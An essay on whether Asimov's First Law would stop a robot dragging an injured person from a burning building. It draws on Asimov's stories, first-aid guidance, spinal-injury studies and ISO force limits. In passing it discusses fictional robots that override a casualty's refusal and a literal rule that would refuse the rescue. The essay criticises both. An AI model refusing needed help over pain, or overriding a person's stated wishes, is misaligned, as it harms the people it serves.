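# Painful rescues and the rule that a robot may not injure a human

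## The rule and the burning-building case

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules for the robots in the American writer Isaac Asimov's science fiction. They first appeared together in "Runaround", a 1942 magazine story that Asimov later collected with eight others in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). The First Law consists of an injury clause, "A robot may not injure a human being", and an inaction clause, "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders, and the Third requires them to protect themselves. Each applies only when it does not conflict with the laws before it.

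Nothing overrides the First Law, but its wording does not rank its two clauses, so a reader cannot tell which takes priority when they conflict. Asimov wanted robots that would not stand by, and he wrote in his memoirs that he added the inaction clause because of Arthur Hugh Clough's satirical poem "The Latest Decalogue", which forbids killing but excuses people from striving "officiously to keep alive".

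### Calo's remark

In 2018 Houston's city council voted to ban what would have been the first sex-robot "brothel" in the United States. That October the technology site Gizmodo, in its series "Giz Asks", asked eight lawyers, philosophers and researchers whether a robot that inflicts pain on request during sadomasochistic sex would break the First Law.

One of the eight was Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. His answer takes up four paragraphs in *Would a BDSM Sex Robot Violate Asimov's First Law of Robotics?*, a reprint by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. He spends most of it arguing, with a comparison to boxing, that an act can break a rule on its face and still call for no remedy. At the end, he writes that without that distinction, a robot could not drag an injured person out of a burning building "because being moved is painful", which "can't be right,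 or at least it shouldn't be how we program our machines".

Calo makes the point briefly, without offering a theory of injury or a method of programming the exception. He expects readers to see that the result is wrong without an argument. He is testing a rule by its consequences. If a ban on injury covers pain and allows no exceptions, it forbids a rescue that almost anyone would want. His "or at least" also separates a claim about what Asimov's law means from a claim about what an engineer ought to build. The second claim would hold even if the law meant exactly what it appears to mean. It is the more interesting claim, and it raises the question, well beyond sex robots, of whether a rule against injury should ever forbid a rescue because the rescue hurts.

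### Reading the law literally

A person with a broken leg lies on the floor of a burning house, and a robot can either drag them out or leave them. If pain is a kind of injury, as Calo's sentence implies, the injury clause forbids dragging them out because it would hurt, and the inaction clause forbids leaving them to burn. The robot therefore breaks the First Law whatever it does. The two clauses conflict here because of the fire, since without it the robot could obey both by not touching the person.

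A designer has to settle the conflict between the injury clause and the inaction clause. If the clauses have equal standing and nothing breaks the tie, the robot freezes, which is no better for the person on the floor than if it had left. If the injury clause ranks first, or is the only one the designer installed, the robot leaves the person to burn. Calo describes this outcome, but he reaches it by quoting only the words "not injure a human being" and omitting the inaction clause. His sentence is therefore incomplete as a reading of Asimov, though it holds as an objection to a bare ban on causing pain.

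Ranking the inaction clause first gets the person out of the burning building. But the ranking ignores the size of each harm, so a robot that always puts preventing harm above avoiding injury could break someone's arm to spare them a bruise.

Two repairs look more promising. The designer can deny that pain is injury, so that the injury clause doesn't apply to dragging the person out, or let the robot compare harms, so that it may cause a small injury to prevent a large harm. Asimov's fiction relies mostly on comparison.

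### What Asimov's robots do

"Runaround" is Asimov's best-known account of how a robot handles conflicting laws. Two engineers on Mercury, Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun, and they send a robot called Speedy to fetch it. Hours later Speedy is still circling the selenium pool. Powell works out that each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, a push whose strength can vary. Donovan gave the order casually, so the push to obey is weak. The makers strengthened the Third Law in this expensive model, so the push away from danger is unusually strong, and it grows as Speedy nears a seepage of carbon monoxide, which eats away iron. The two pushes cancel out at a certain distance from the pool, so Speedy keeps circling at that distance.

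The men try to move Speedy by releasing more of the gas near him. He backs away, but returns to his circle as the gas disperses. Powell finally walks out into sunlight that would soon kill him. The First Law outweighs the other two, so Speedy carries him into the shade.

The stalemate in this plot is between the Second Law and the Third, not between the injury clause and the inaction clause. The same mechanism would still apply to the burning house. The push against causing some pain would be weak and the push against letting a person burn would be strong, so the robot would drag the person out. However, where the harm of moving someone is close to the harm of leaving them, a robot that adds up pushes might hover over the casualty, much as Speedy circles the pool.

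In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, written for computing professionals, Clarke (1993) treated the stories as engineering thought experiments and noticed the same danger. A single law can cause deadlock, for instance when two people face equal danger and the robot can save only one. In a later Asimov novel that Clarke quotes, robots break such ties by choosing unpredictably and sticking to the choice. The novel also gives the injury clause slightly more weight, so if the harms are about equal, harm done by acting generally outweighs harm done by standing by. This would not stop a robot from dragging someone out of a fire, because burning to death is far worse than the pain of the rescue.

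"Little Lost Robot", another of the stories in *I, Robot*, deals with the two clauses directly. Physicists at a research station sometimes have to work briefly in gamma radiation too weak to affect them, and the robots rush in to drag them out. A slightly stronger field destroys the robots' brains before they arrive. The staff explain that a man can safely stay in the field for half an hour, but the robots reply that he might forget and stay an hour. Strict orders fail too, because obedience ranks below the First Law. So the government has the manufacturer build a few robots whose First Law contains only the injury clause.

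Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, is appalled when she finds out, and explains how such a robot could kill. It could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it is quick enough to catch the weight in time. Letting go does not itself injure him, but once the weight is falling under gravity, the robot may change its mind and not catch it.

These altered robots are the closest thing in the story to the machine in Calo's sentence. If pain counts as injury, such a robot must leave a person in the burning house. If pain does not count, it may drag the person out, but the injury clause alone does not require this, so the robot would need another reason to attempt the rescue.

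The normal robots have the opposite fault. To find an altered robot hiding among sixty-two normal ones, Calvin's team drops a weight towards a seated man ten times, knocking it aside each time with a beam. The normal robots leap forward every time, although by the third or fourth trial they must know that he is safe. The inaction clause makes them react to apparent danger regardless of the evidence.

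Asimov also wrote a rescue similar to Calo's in his first robot story, "Robbie". A little girl, Gloria, runs into the path of a factory tractor. Robbie, her robot nursemaid, snatches her up at full speed, knocking the breath out of her, and the tractor crosses the spot half a second later. Clarke thinks Robbie judged that being winded would harm her less than being run over. That is an inference, since Asimov shows the rescue from outside and doesn't describe Robbie weighing the harms. Being winded is also a very minor harm. But as in Calo's case, the same person suffers the lesser harm and escapes the greater one.

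In "Evidence", Calvin's colleague Alfred Lanning insists that a robot may not harm a human being, whatever that human being deserves. Calvin asks him about a madman who is about to set fire to a house with people in it. They agree that a robot would stop him and would do its best not to kill him. If he died anyway, Calvin says, the robot would need psychotherapy, because it might go mad from having "broken Rule One to adhere to Rule One in a higher sense". This is a harder case than the person with the broken leg, because the madman bears the harm and other people get the benefit. Calvin's description is still useful, because she calls the killing a breach of the rule even though the robot had a good reason for it.

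Asimov's ordinary robots weigh harms against each other, so they would not leave people to burn just because moving them hurts. The stories give no method for this weighing, since "potentials" are a plot device and nobody has to compute one. Asimov also knew how far an exception might stretch. Clarke quotes the human hero of the later novels, who sourly rewords the First Law so that a robot must not hurt anyone unless it can find a way to prove that the hurt is for that person's ultimate good.

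### Pain, injury and harm

Much of the trouble so far comes from using one word for pain, injury and harm. Pain is an unpleasant experience that may occur with or without damage to the body. Injury is damage to the body. Harm is whatever makes a person worse off, and philosophers disagree about what the person's condition should be compared with.

Pain, bodily damage and harm can each occur without the others. Dragging someone by the shoulders may jolt a broken leg and hurt a great deal without damaging the leg further. Someone who has lost feeling below the neck may suffer further damage to the spine without noticing. A surgeon who amputates a crushed foot to save a life damages the body severely, but few patients would say the operation left them worse off than dying would have. Theft can harm a person without any physical contact.

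Asimov was careless about the difference between injury and harm. His First Law has "injure" in one clause and "harm" in the other, but when the general in "Little Lost Robot" recites it, he uses "harm" in both. Gizmodo's respondents also split between the two words. Bethany Monaghan Wilson, a law student who had written a thesis on sex robots, suggested that pain differs from harm and that a robot causing only pain would keep the law, which "specifically mentions harm". But the law uses "harm" only in the clause about inaction; the clause about the robot's own actions uses "injure". The philosopher Tom Sorell thought that sadomasochistic sex often involves injury, that the injured person may enjoy it, and that a robot that takes part cannot be obeying Asimov's laws. Patrick Lin, also a philosopher, instead considered "net-harm", the harm left once the benefits are counted.

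Definitions leave open how a robot would recognise injury or harm in an actual person. Julie Carpenter, who studies how people interact with technology, raised this question in the same survey, and also asked whether a robot would judge differently for a young adult and an old one. In a rescue, a pull that bruises one person may break another's hip, and the robot has to choose its grip before it can tell how frail the person is.

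### Five cases

If injury means damage to the body, Calo's example is easy. Changing its details one or two at a time produces harder cases, and a proposal that handles the original may fail on them.

In the fire case, a person with a broken leg lies in a burning building. Dragging them out hurts but does no lasting damage, so pain is the only reason against the rescue. Any acceptable wording of the rule must at least permit this rescue.

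In the spine case, the building is still on fire, but the casualty may have a spinal injury that moving them could worsen. Disregarding pain no longer helps, because the robot risks causing real and perhaps permanent damage. It also has to act without knowing whether the spine is injured or whether dragging the person would make it worse. The case tests whether a rule can permit a serious risk of injury when the fire will very probably kill the person otherwise.

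In the roadside case, a person with a possible spinal injury lies in a crashed car that is not on fire, and an ambulance is on its way. Moving them is about as dangerous as in the spine case, but waiting is less dangerous, so it seems the robot should wait. This case tests whether an exception to the rule is too broad. A robot with a simple instruction to drag injured people clear would fail the test. The robots in "Little Lost Robot" might also fail, because they could reason that crashed cars sometimes catch fire and that they can't take the risk.

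The trapped-limb case is a variation on the burning-building case in which the robot can free the person only by breaking or cutting off a limb. The injury is certain and severe, and the robot inflicts it deliberately as the means of rescue. Under a rule that compares only total harm, this is another large injury weighed against a death. The case tests whether it also matters how the injury comes about.

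Finally, in the refusal case, the person in the fire is conscious and tells the robot not to move them. The physical facts can be the same as in the fire case, so if the robot ought to act differently, the person's words are the reason. Asimov's robots would disregard the refusal, because an order falls under the Second Law and gives way to the First. When Powell is out in the sun on Mercury, he orders the clumsy old robot that carried him there to stay away, since he wants Speedy to come instead. It keeps walking towards him and tells him that he is in danger. Under the First Law, a robot would treat a person who is panicking the same way as one who understands the danger and still refuses.

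## What moving an injured person does, and when first aiders do it anyway

The fire case is set up so that dragging the person out does no lasting damage, but no rescuer can count on that with a real broken leg. First aiders face this uncertainty whenever they move someone. The rule they follow is to avoid moving people with certain injuries, but still to pull casualties out of fires.

### How moving can injure

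Moving a broken limb will almost certainly hurt, because the ends of the bone shift and press on the tissue around them. They can also injure nerves and blood vessels, or break through the skin and open the wound to infection. In first-aid guidelines written with the American Red Cross, the American Heart Association (2024) suggests leaving a deformed limb as it is unless it must be straightened for safe and prompt transport. Dragging someone by a broken leg pulls on the fracture much as straightening it does. A broken thighbone or pelvis can also bleed heavily enough to threaten life, sometimes with no visible blood, and movement may disturb clots that have begun to slow the bleeding.

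The spinal cord runs down a canal inside the vertebrae. If a fall or a crash has left the vertebrae unstable, further movement might let one slip and crush the cord, and the person could lose feeling or movement below that level. This is the traditional explanation for why some people get worse after an accident. In *Cervical spine immobilisation following blunt trauma in pre-hospital and emergency care*, Pandor, Essat and colleagues (2024) describe another explanation, which doctors now think is more likely in most cases. Swelling and bleeding build up inside the canal, which has no spare room, and this could continue even if nobody touched the patient. If this process accounts for most of the later paralysis, a robot that refuses to move people with spinal injuries prevents less harm than its designers might suppose.

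### The current rule

Under the American guidelines, a first aider who suspects an injury to the neck, back, hip or pelvis should leave a responsive, normally breathing person in the position found, "unless the area is unsafe". If it is, the first aider should move the person somewhere safe if that is possible and doesn't endanger the first aider. The condition about the rescuer's own safety matters less for a robot, because Asimov's Third Law puts its survival below a human being's, but the robot still has a reason to protect itself, since it can't complete the rescue if it breaks down.

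First aiders have to recognise what counts as "unsafe", though some advice names particular dangers. The American Heart Association advises moving people with hypothermia out of the cold and people with heatstroke out of the heat. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 First Aid* (Djärv, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) advises getting a drowning person out of the water as soon as possible, but reserves entering the water for trained rescuers. *Emergency Care* (Limmer and O'Keefe, 2016), a textbook for ambulance crews, lists three situations that call for an emergency move: a hazardous scene, a life-threatening condition that the crew can't treat without repositioning the patient, and a patient who blocks the way to others.

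First aiders may also need to move someone because of the person's own condition, rather than a danger around them. Someone who isn't breathing has to lie on their back for resuscitation, even if their spine may be injured. Djärv and colleagues advise first aiders to keep the neck as still as they can after a fall or a road accident, but opening the airway always takes priority over holding the neck in line. If the person is unresponsive and face down, and the airway needs opening, several helpers should roll them over together, keeping the neck in line with the body. First aiders therefore know in advance which harm to put first, since a blocked airway can kill within minutes, while the damage from turning someone over is uncertain.

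Djärv and colleagues also warn against forcing an uncooperative person into any position, because the force may make an injury worse. Their warning is based on physical harm rather than the person's right to refuse. It is also relevant when a casualty refuses rescue, because fighting the robot's grip makes the drag more dangerous.

This rule rests more on experience and common sense than on data. The American guidelines give their strongest grade to the recommendations on moving people but class the evidence as expert opinion. The writing group looked for studies of moving injured people in first aid and found none. Evidence is thin for first aid in general, and none of the 179 recommendations in the guidelines has evidence of the highest level.

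### Ways of dragging

An emergency drag is quick and needs only one rescuer. What it protects depends on where the rescuer takes hold.

St John, the New Zealand ambulance organisation, prefers a leg drag when the casualty has no obvious leg injury. The first aider crouches, grips the ankles and leans back, using body weight to pull. If the legs are injured, the first aider pulls the casualty's arms above the head, grips the elbows and holds them firmly against the head. The arms support the head and stop it dragging on the ground.

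CERT-LA, which trains volunteers in Los Angeles to respond to disasters, is more critical of the ankle pull because the unsupported head may bounce over bumps. It prefers a shoulder pull, in which the rescuer grasps the clothing under the shoulders and keeps an arm on each side of the head. This is harder on the rescuer, who has to bend at the waist. A blanket is better still, but someone has to roll or lift the casualty onto it first. Whatever the grip, the rescuer should pull as closely in line with the body as possible, because a sideways tug would bend the spine or twist a broken limb. Limmer and O'Keefe advise moving the casualty head first on a slope.

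These two organisations disagree about the ankles, but in the fire case both sets of advice lead to a pull from the upper body because the person has a broken leg. A robot needs this knowledge as much as it needs permission to act. If its rule allows the rescue but doesn't specify where to grip, it may take hold of whatever is nearest, which could be the broken leg. The gentlest option, a blanket lift, may be useless in a fire because it takes at least six people and time to prepare, though St John regards it as the only safe lift in first aid.

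### How often handling makes a spinal injury worse

Much of the fear of moving people rests on old figures, several of which appear in *Does turning trauma patients with an unstable spinal injury from the supine* (Hyldmo, Vist and colleagues, 2015). In 1957 Rogers wrote that one patient in ten developed new or worse symptoms of cord damage during emergency care, diagnosis or treatment. Geisler and colleagues reported in 1966 that 29 of 958 people with spinal injuries, about 3 per cent, developed delayed paralysis. They attributed every case to a failure to recognise the unstable spine and protect it. Toscano reported in 1988 that a much higher share, 32 of 124 patients (26 per cent), deteriorated severely between the accident and their arrival at a spinal unit.

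None of these figures isolates the effect of handling. Toscano admitted that because the decline developed over time, nobody could tell whether swelling, a problem with the blood supply or rough handling had caused it. Geisler's team was more confident, but a patient who deteriorates after being moved may have done so for another reason.

Hyldmo and colleagues searched 1,164 publications for direct evidence on turning a patient from the back onto the side, and found no clinical study that measured whether it made patients worse. Most of the evidence they found came from cadavers. Researchers had created unstable spinal injuries and measured how far the bones moved during a "logroll", in which helpers turn the body in one piece. The bones of the neck typically slid 4 or 5 millimetres. Nobody knows how much movement it takes to damage a living person's spinal cord, so researchers can't estimate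 the risk of paralysis from these measurements. In a study of 18 living patients with fractures lower in the spine, up to six showed significant displacement, depending on the direction measured, but none lost any function.

Evidence from lawsuits is more worrying. BestBETs' *Does Spinal Immobilisation affect the risk of neurological deterioration in blunt trauma*, a short evidence review for emergency doctors, summarises work by Todd and colleagues on 59 patients whose injuries had led to litigation. Of these, 27 had deteriorated, and in 23 the probable cause was a failure to immobilise the spine. This is some evidence that careless handling harms people, but it doesn't show how often, since patients who recover well seldom sue. The same review cites a literature search by Oto and colleagues, who found only 41 published cases of early deterioration, in 12 papers. That may be an undercount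 if hospitals are reluctant to write up their mistakes.

Other studies compare patients whose necks were strapped still with patients whose necks were not. Pandor and colleagues found six such studies, with 8,207 participants, and the more strictly immobilised group did not do better in any of them. In the best known, Hauswald compared 334 fully immobilised patients in the United States with 120 patients in Malaysia who were not immobilised. Among those with neck injuries, the rates of neurological disability did not clearly differ. Hauswald's explanation is that breaking a spine takes a great deal of force, and that later movements add little.

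This evidence supports moving people less strongly than it appears to. Most of the six studies had a serious or critical risk of bias. In an Australian study of about 2,000 patients, nine patients with collars and none without developed new neurological problems in hospital. But crews had put collars on people who were already worse off, and only two of the nine cases came from the spine. Pandor and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence for a benefit doesn't prove there is none. A British randomised trial comparing full immobilisation with a looser method was due to finish in October 2025. But even a good trial of two ways to transport patients can't show how people dragged across a floor by a rescuer fare compared with people left where they are.

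Rescue crews have traditionally cut crashed cars apart around their occupants to protect the spine, which takes about half an hour. In *Assessing spinal movement during four extrication methods*, Nutbeam, Fenwick and colleagues (2022) fitted motion sensors to six healthy volunteers in neck collars and recorded 230 exits from cars. The largest forward or backward movement at the neck averaged 2.6 millimetres when the volunteers climbed out by themselves. When crews took them out, it averaged 5.2 millimetres with the roof removed, 5.9 with a side removed and 6.2 through the driver's door. Climbing out alone took 6.4 seconds. The two methods that involve cutting took about a minute, excluding the cutting itself, which the crews had done beforehand.

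The volunteers had no injuries, pain or shock, so the figures may not apply to someone with a broken neck. Nutbeam and colleagues nevertheless recommend that people get out by themselves if they can, and that crews use the fastest available method for those who can't. They also cite earlier work showing that only 0.7 per cent of people trapped after a crash have a spinal cord injury. A robot should therefore not assume that a slow, careful-looking method is gentler, and it should ask whether the person can get out alone, or with an arm to lean on, before it takes hold of them.

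### How long a fire leaves

Heat, smoke or poisonous gas can kill a person in a burning room, and the smoke and gas often arrive before the flames. Hot smoke makes the lining of the airway swell, and the American Heart Association warns that the swelling can quickly close the airway. Smoke also carries carbon monoxide, which takes the place of oxygen in the blood.

Fire engineers estimate the effect of carbon monoxide from the dose, which is the concentration multiplied by the time spent breathing it. The international standard ISO 13571 puts the dose that would incapacitate a typical adult at about 35,000 ppm-minutes (parts per million times minutes). A person would reach that dose in about seven minutes at 5,000 ppm, or three and a half minutes at 10,000 ppm. Other gases and the heat shorten these times. While a robot deliberates over whether to move someone with a broken leg, that person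 keeps breathing smoke and the dose rises.

Heat sets a harder limit, because nobody without protection survives what firefighters call flashover. This happens when hot gas under the ceiling reaches roughly 600°C and radiates enough heat to ignite nearly everything in the room at once. In *Analysis of Changing Residential Fire Dynamics* (2012), Stephen Kerber of the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories found that living rooms with modern, largely synthetic furniture reached flashover in less than five minutes, while rooms furnished in an older style took about half an hour. Before flashover, the air near the floor is cooler and clearer, which helps a casualty who is lying down and a rescuer who stays low.

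Given these times, dragging the casualty out is much safer than leaving them, even on pessimistic assumptions about the spine. Suppose the casualty has a serious spinal injury, and that bad handling caused every decline Toscano counted. About one such person in four would then get much worse if moved. Leaving them in a room minutes from flashover would almost certainly kill them. The one-in-four estimate is crude, and a drag may be rougher than the handling Toscano's patients received, but rescue would still be the better choice even if the risk from the drag were considerably higher.

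Some fires, such as a pan smoking two rooms away behind a closed door, may leave time to call for help and find a blanket. A robot that drags people whenever there is a fire will sometimes injure someone it could have moved properly five minutes later.

### What a robot could take from the rule

First aiders keep an injured person still unless the person is in danger. Asimov's inaction clause has no default of keeping people still. It covers any harm the robot could prevent, which is how the robots in "Little Lost Robot" came to drag healthy men out of harmless radiation. Guideline writers have also largely compared the risks for first aiders in advance. They judged that a dangerous place outweighs a suspected spinal injury, so a bystander doesn't have to work out the odds of paralysis against the odds of burning. Asimov's robots must weigh the risks on the spot, and the First Law includes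 no instructions for how to hold someone.

In the fire case, a robot following the first aiders' rule drags the person out by the shoulders or clothing, supporting the head and keeping the broken leg in line with the body. It adjusts how it pulls because of the person's pain, but still moves them. Engineers can limit the robot's grip force, but if the limit is too low to drag an adult, the rescue will fail.

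When the person may have a spinal injury, the robot makes the same decision but takes more care with the neck. It may spend a few seconds finding a better hold if the smoke allows, and a robot with more than two arms might support the head while pulling. The robot doesn't wait to find out whether the spine is broken, because it has no way to check in a burning room.

In the roadside case, the robot calls the ambulance, asks the person to keep still and stays with them. The mere possibility of fire does not justify moving them, or first aiders would pull everyone out of every wreck. The guidelines leave first aiders to judge how likely a fire must be before the area counts as unsafe, and a programmer would have to settle that question. Traffic raises the same difficulty. A car stopped in a fast lane is in danger even without a fire, though a robot might be able to warn oncoming drivers instead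 of moving the casualty. If smoke starts coming from under the bonnet, the robot should get the person out. It should also do so if they stop breathing, even if there is no fire, because nobody can give proper chest compressions to a person sitting in a car seat.

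## Telling pain from injury by definition and by measured force

The simplest way to fix the First Law is to define "injure" as causing damage to the body only. The pain of being dragged then no longer counts against a rescue, so the designer doesn't need to add an exception for rescues and the robot doesn't need to weigh the pain against the rescue.

### Defining injury as damage

Medicine separates pain from damage. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. The words "potential" and "resembling" allow for pain without damage, such as pain felt in an amputated limb. The association also treats pain as an experience rather than a signal in the nerves, so a robot can't observe it directly. It can only detect a cry, a grimace or a flinch, which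 frightened people also produce.

In the Gizmodo survey, Bethany Monaghan Wilson defended a sadomasochistic robot by distinguishing pain from harm, but she added that existing sex robots could not distinguish the two. The most advanced could remember only simple facts about their users, so they might not recognize any limits. She expected robots to be able to tell pain from harm by the time they were strong enough to injure people. That seems optimistic, because industrial arms have been strong enough to kill for decades, and many work behind fences because they can't detect a person in their way.

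Ruth Aylett, who works on artificial intelligence at Heriot-Watt University, tentatively suggested a different definition in the same survey. A robot's action would count as harm if people would call it harmful when a human did it. People don't accuse a firefighter of harming someone he drags out of a fire, so the definition would allow a robot to do the same. Aylett objected to her own suggestion because a robot is a machine, not a person. The definition would also be difficult to program because it relies on human judgement, which the robot lacks.

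The damage definition is easier to apply, but even in the fire case it has to allow some damage, because a firm grip can leave a bruise, which is damaged tissue.

It does worse in the spine case. Dragging the person may damage the spinal cord, so a rule against risking such damage forbids the rescue, although the fire will very probably kill them. Permitting small risks of damage and forbidding large ones wouldn't solve this, because moving the casualty is about as dangerous in the roadside case as in the spine case. Any limit that allowed the rescue would also let the robot pull the roadside casualty out of a car for no reason. The rule has to take account of the fire, and a definition of injury doesn't do that.

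Under the definition, the robot may not carry out the rescue in the trapped-limb case, because the rescue is certain to cause damage. In the refusal case, the robot may drag the person out against their will if doing so causes no damage.

The definition would also permit torture. Electric shocks and forced postures can cause agony without lasting damage, and a robot forbidden only to damage bodies could inflict both. The United Nations Convention against Torture avoids this gap because it defines torture in terms of severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, and does not require injury. A designer could add a similar rule against causing severe pain, but being dragged across a floor with a broken leg is severely painful, so the new rule would bring back Calo's problem. The robot would then have to distinguish the pain a rescuer causes from the pain a torturer causes by its purpose, or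 by what the person in pain gains from it.

### Force limits for robots that touch people

Even a rule restricted to damage needs a threshold, and engineers have written one for a narrower problem, factory robots that share a workspace with people. One method in the International Organization for Standardization's technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016) is power and force limiting, which allows a robot to touch a worker as long as the contact stays below certain limits.

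DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the limits that ISO adopted. They cover 29 points on the body in 12 regions. Force limits range from 65 newtons on the face, roughly the weight of 6.6 kilograms, to 220 newtons on the thighs and knees. Pressure limits range from 110 newtons per square centimetre at the temple and jaw muscle to 300 on the pad of the forefinger.

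A contact has to stay within both the pressure limit and the force limit. The pressure limit covers edges and corners, which concentrate a small force on a small area. A broad or padded surface may put little pressure on the skin and still overload the tissue underneath, so the total force is limited too.

These figures apply when the robot clamps part of the body, which engineers call quasi-static contact. The limits double for a brief impact from which the person can recoil, except on the skull, forehead and face, where the table gives no impact limits.

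In 2025 ISO moved these safety requirements for collaborative work into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its main standard for industrial robots. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) reproduces that edition for Britain. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), power and force limiting is now a binding requirement, while the table for the 29 points has become an "informative" annex, meaning it offers guidance.

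### How researchers measured the onset of pain

DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the University of Mainz experiment that the pressure limits come from. Researchers held each of about 100 volunteers still with equipment such as vacuum mattresses and pressed a plunger against the 29 points in turn. The plunger had a face 14 millimetres square with rounded edges, and its force rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second. Volunteers pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt. The team collected about 9,000 usable measurements.

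The limit for each point is the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so three-quarters of them had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached it. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a trade association's summary, says that incidental contact "shall not result in pain or injury", but a contact exactly at the limit would hurt most people slightly.

DGUV explains in its notes to the table that the force limits come instead from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of injuries below grade 1, the "minor" grade, on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Only the pressure column shows where pain began, although engineers often call the whole table a list of pain limits.

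Later measurements cast doubt on that column. In *Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), Behrens and Pliske report testing volunteers in Magdeburg with the same type of machine. At most points, pain began at much lower pressures. They recommend a limit of 60 newtons per square centimetre at the shoulder joint, compared with the Mainz figure of 160. Their comparison group had only ten people, against more than 100 in Mainz, but a South Korean study got results similar to theirs. Behrens and Pliske also measured the force at which pain begins under a blunt, padded surface, and propose 70 newtons at the shoulder instead of 210.

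### Why the limit is pain

A worker beside a collaborative robot may get bumped during normal work. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says that because such collisions can't be ruled out, their effects must be slight and tolerable. Depending on the risk, the limit is either the point where pain begins or the point where injury begins, meaning swelling or a small bruise. An employer has little excuse for using a machine that regularly hurts people if slowing or padding it would prevent this.

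Pain is also easier to study, because researchers can ask volunteers to stop a test when it starts to hurt but can't press on them until they are injured. Behrens and Pliske found that the forces that cause pain are well below those that can cause severe injury, so a limit based on pain leaves a margin of safety. Even so, the doctors advising them ruled out any test on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, so the limits for that muscle are estimates.

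To find out how wide the margin is, Han, Park and colleagues kept pressing after pain began (*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, 2022). They tested the same 29 points on 40 healthy men in their twenties and stopped when each man could bear no more. A few men had red or bruised skin afterwards, but a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. Han and colleagues suggest basing the limits on maximum bearable pain so that robots can work faster with little extra risk.

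Their results give some support to a rule that separates pain from injury, because they show that a robot's grip can hurt a great deal and do almost no damage, at least to a healthy young man. Nobody has shown that the same margin between pain and injury exists for an old person with brittle bones, or for anyone whose leg is already broken.

### Dragging an 80-kilogram person

The force needed to drag someone along a level floor at a steady speed is the person's mass times the acceleration due to gravity times the coefficient of friction between the body and the floor. For an 80-kilogram person and a coefficient of 0.5, that is 80 × 9.81 × 0.5, or about 390 newtons. Getting the body moving usually takes a little more force.

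A drag is a sustained pull, so the nearest comparison is with the limits for clamping, which are all below 390 newtons. If the robot pulls equally with two hands, each hand applies about 195 newtons. The table lists the limits at five places where a rescuer might take hold, along with the forces that Han and colleagues measured there, which are also third quartiles.

| Where the robot holds | ISO/TS 15066 clamping limit | Pain begins | Most pain bearable |
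|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder joint | 210 N | 45 N | 255 N |
| Upper arm (deltoid muscle) | 150 N | 59 N | 307 N |
| Forearm muscle | 160 N | 45 N | 236 N |
| Wrist end of the forearm (radial bone) | 160 N | 51 N | 315 N |
| Calf muscle | 130 N | 84 N | 382 N |

A two-handed pull is just within the limit at the shoulders but exceeds it on the arms or calves. At all five places, it would hurt most healthy men but stay below the highest force in the table. A one-handed pull would be more than most of them could bear.

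Small changes in the floor or the person's weight alter the result. On a smoother floor with a coefficient of friction of 0.3, each hand pulls with about 118 newtons, which is within all five limits. If the person weighs 100 kilograms and the coefficient is 0.5, each hand pulls with about 245 newtons, which exceeds every clamping limit in the specification. A robot that used these limits to define injury would therefore refuse to drag a heavy person off a carpet, although it would rescue a light person from a polished floor.

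The force of the grip may be higher than these figures. Suppose the robot holds each upper arm between two pads by friction. If the coefficient of friction between pad and sleeve is also 0.5, each pad has to press with 195 newtons to stop the arm slipping, which is more than the 150 newtons allowed on the upper arm. Hooking the hands under the armpits or pulling on clothing avoids most of this squeezing.

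Pressure is less of a problem. A pull of 195 newtons, spread over a pad of 50 square centimetres, produces a pressure of about 4 newtons per square centimetre, far below even the lower limits that Behrens and Pliske propose. A designer can therefore reduce the pain by making the robot's hands broad and soft, but this doesn't reduce the force needed to move the person.

The comparison is also weak because the researchers pressed straight into the skin, whereas a drag also pulls on the joints, and the table has no limits for that. A healthy person of 80 kilograms can hang from a bar by both hands, which puts about 390 newtons through each arm, twice the load of the two-handed drag, but an injured shoulder might not withstand even the drag.

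Above all, the limits were written for unintended contact in industry, not for deliberate handling. ISO (2025) excludes "lifting or transporting people" from the scope of ISO 10218-2, along with healthcare robots and publicly accessible service robots. The standard assumes a workplace where only working adults are near the robot. A drag may therefore be safe even if it exceeds the limits, or unsafe even if it stays within them.

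Factory and rescue robots should also respond differently to excessive force. When a factory robot presses too hard on someone, it should stop, though the factory loses some production. DGUV also requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free. A rescue robot that lets go whenever its grip exceeds 150 newtons drops the casualty in the smoke, and it may do so again at every attempt.

Designers of robots for close contact with people have often gone lower still. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) describes a humanoid that learned to limit its contact forces. Its designers used a cap of 15 newtons. Even on a contact area of a quarter of a square centimetre, that force produces a pressure of 60 newtons per square centimetre, which is below the ISO limits for the chest, back and shoulders. Each hand would need thirteen times the capped force for the drag. But the cap is adjustable. During training,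 the designers changed it every five seconds and gave the current value to the robot's control program as an input, so the robot learned to work under a range of caps. A rescue robot might use the same method, with a low cap for ordinary contact and a much higher one for emergencies, but its makers would have to train it to handle people at those forces and decide what counts as an emergency.

### The standard for personal-care robots

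A separate standard, ISO 13482 (2014), covers robots that assist people outside industry, including machines that carry a person or support their movements. These robots have to touch people to do their job, so not every contact can be treated as an accident. The standard relies on a risk assessment of the particular robot, its users and its tasks. The maker identifies the hazards and removes as much of the danger as possible through the design, then adds protective measures such as limits on speed and force, and finally warns users about the remaining risk.

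This suits a rescue robot better than a table of pain limits, because the assessment can account for the purpose of the contact and the person's frailty. The maker must also justify the figure it uses for dragging the person. The standard excludes medical devices and military robots, which include some of the machines most likely to move injured people.

### Robots that already move people

Since the 2000s, Japanese researchers have been building robots to lift patients. In 2011 the research institute RIKEN and its industrial partner presented RIBA-II, which could lift a person weighing up to 80 kilograms from the floor in its padded arms. A carer guided it by touching sensors on its body. In 2015 RIKEN presented Robear, an experimental robot for moving patients between bed and wheelchair.

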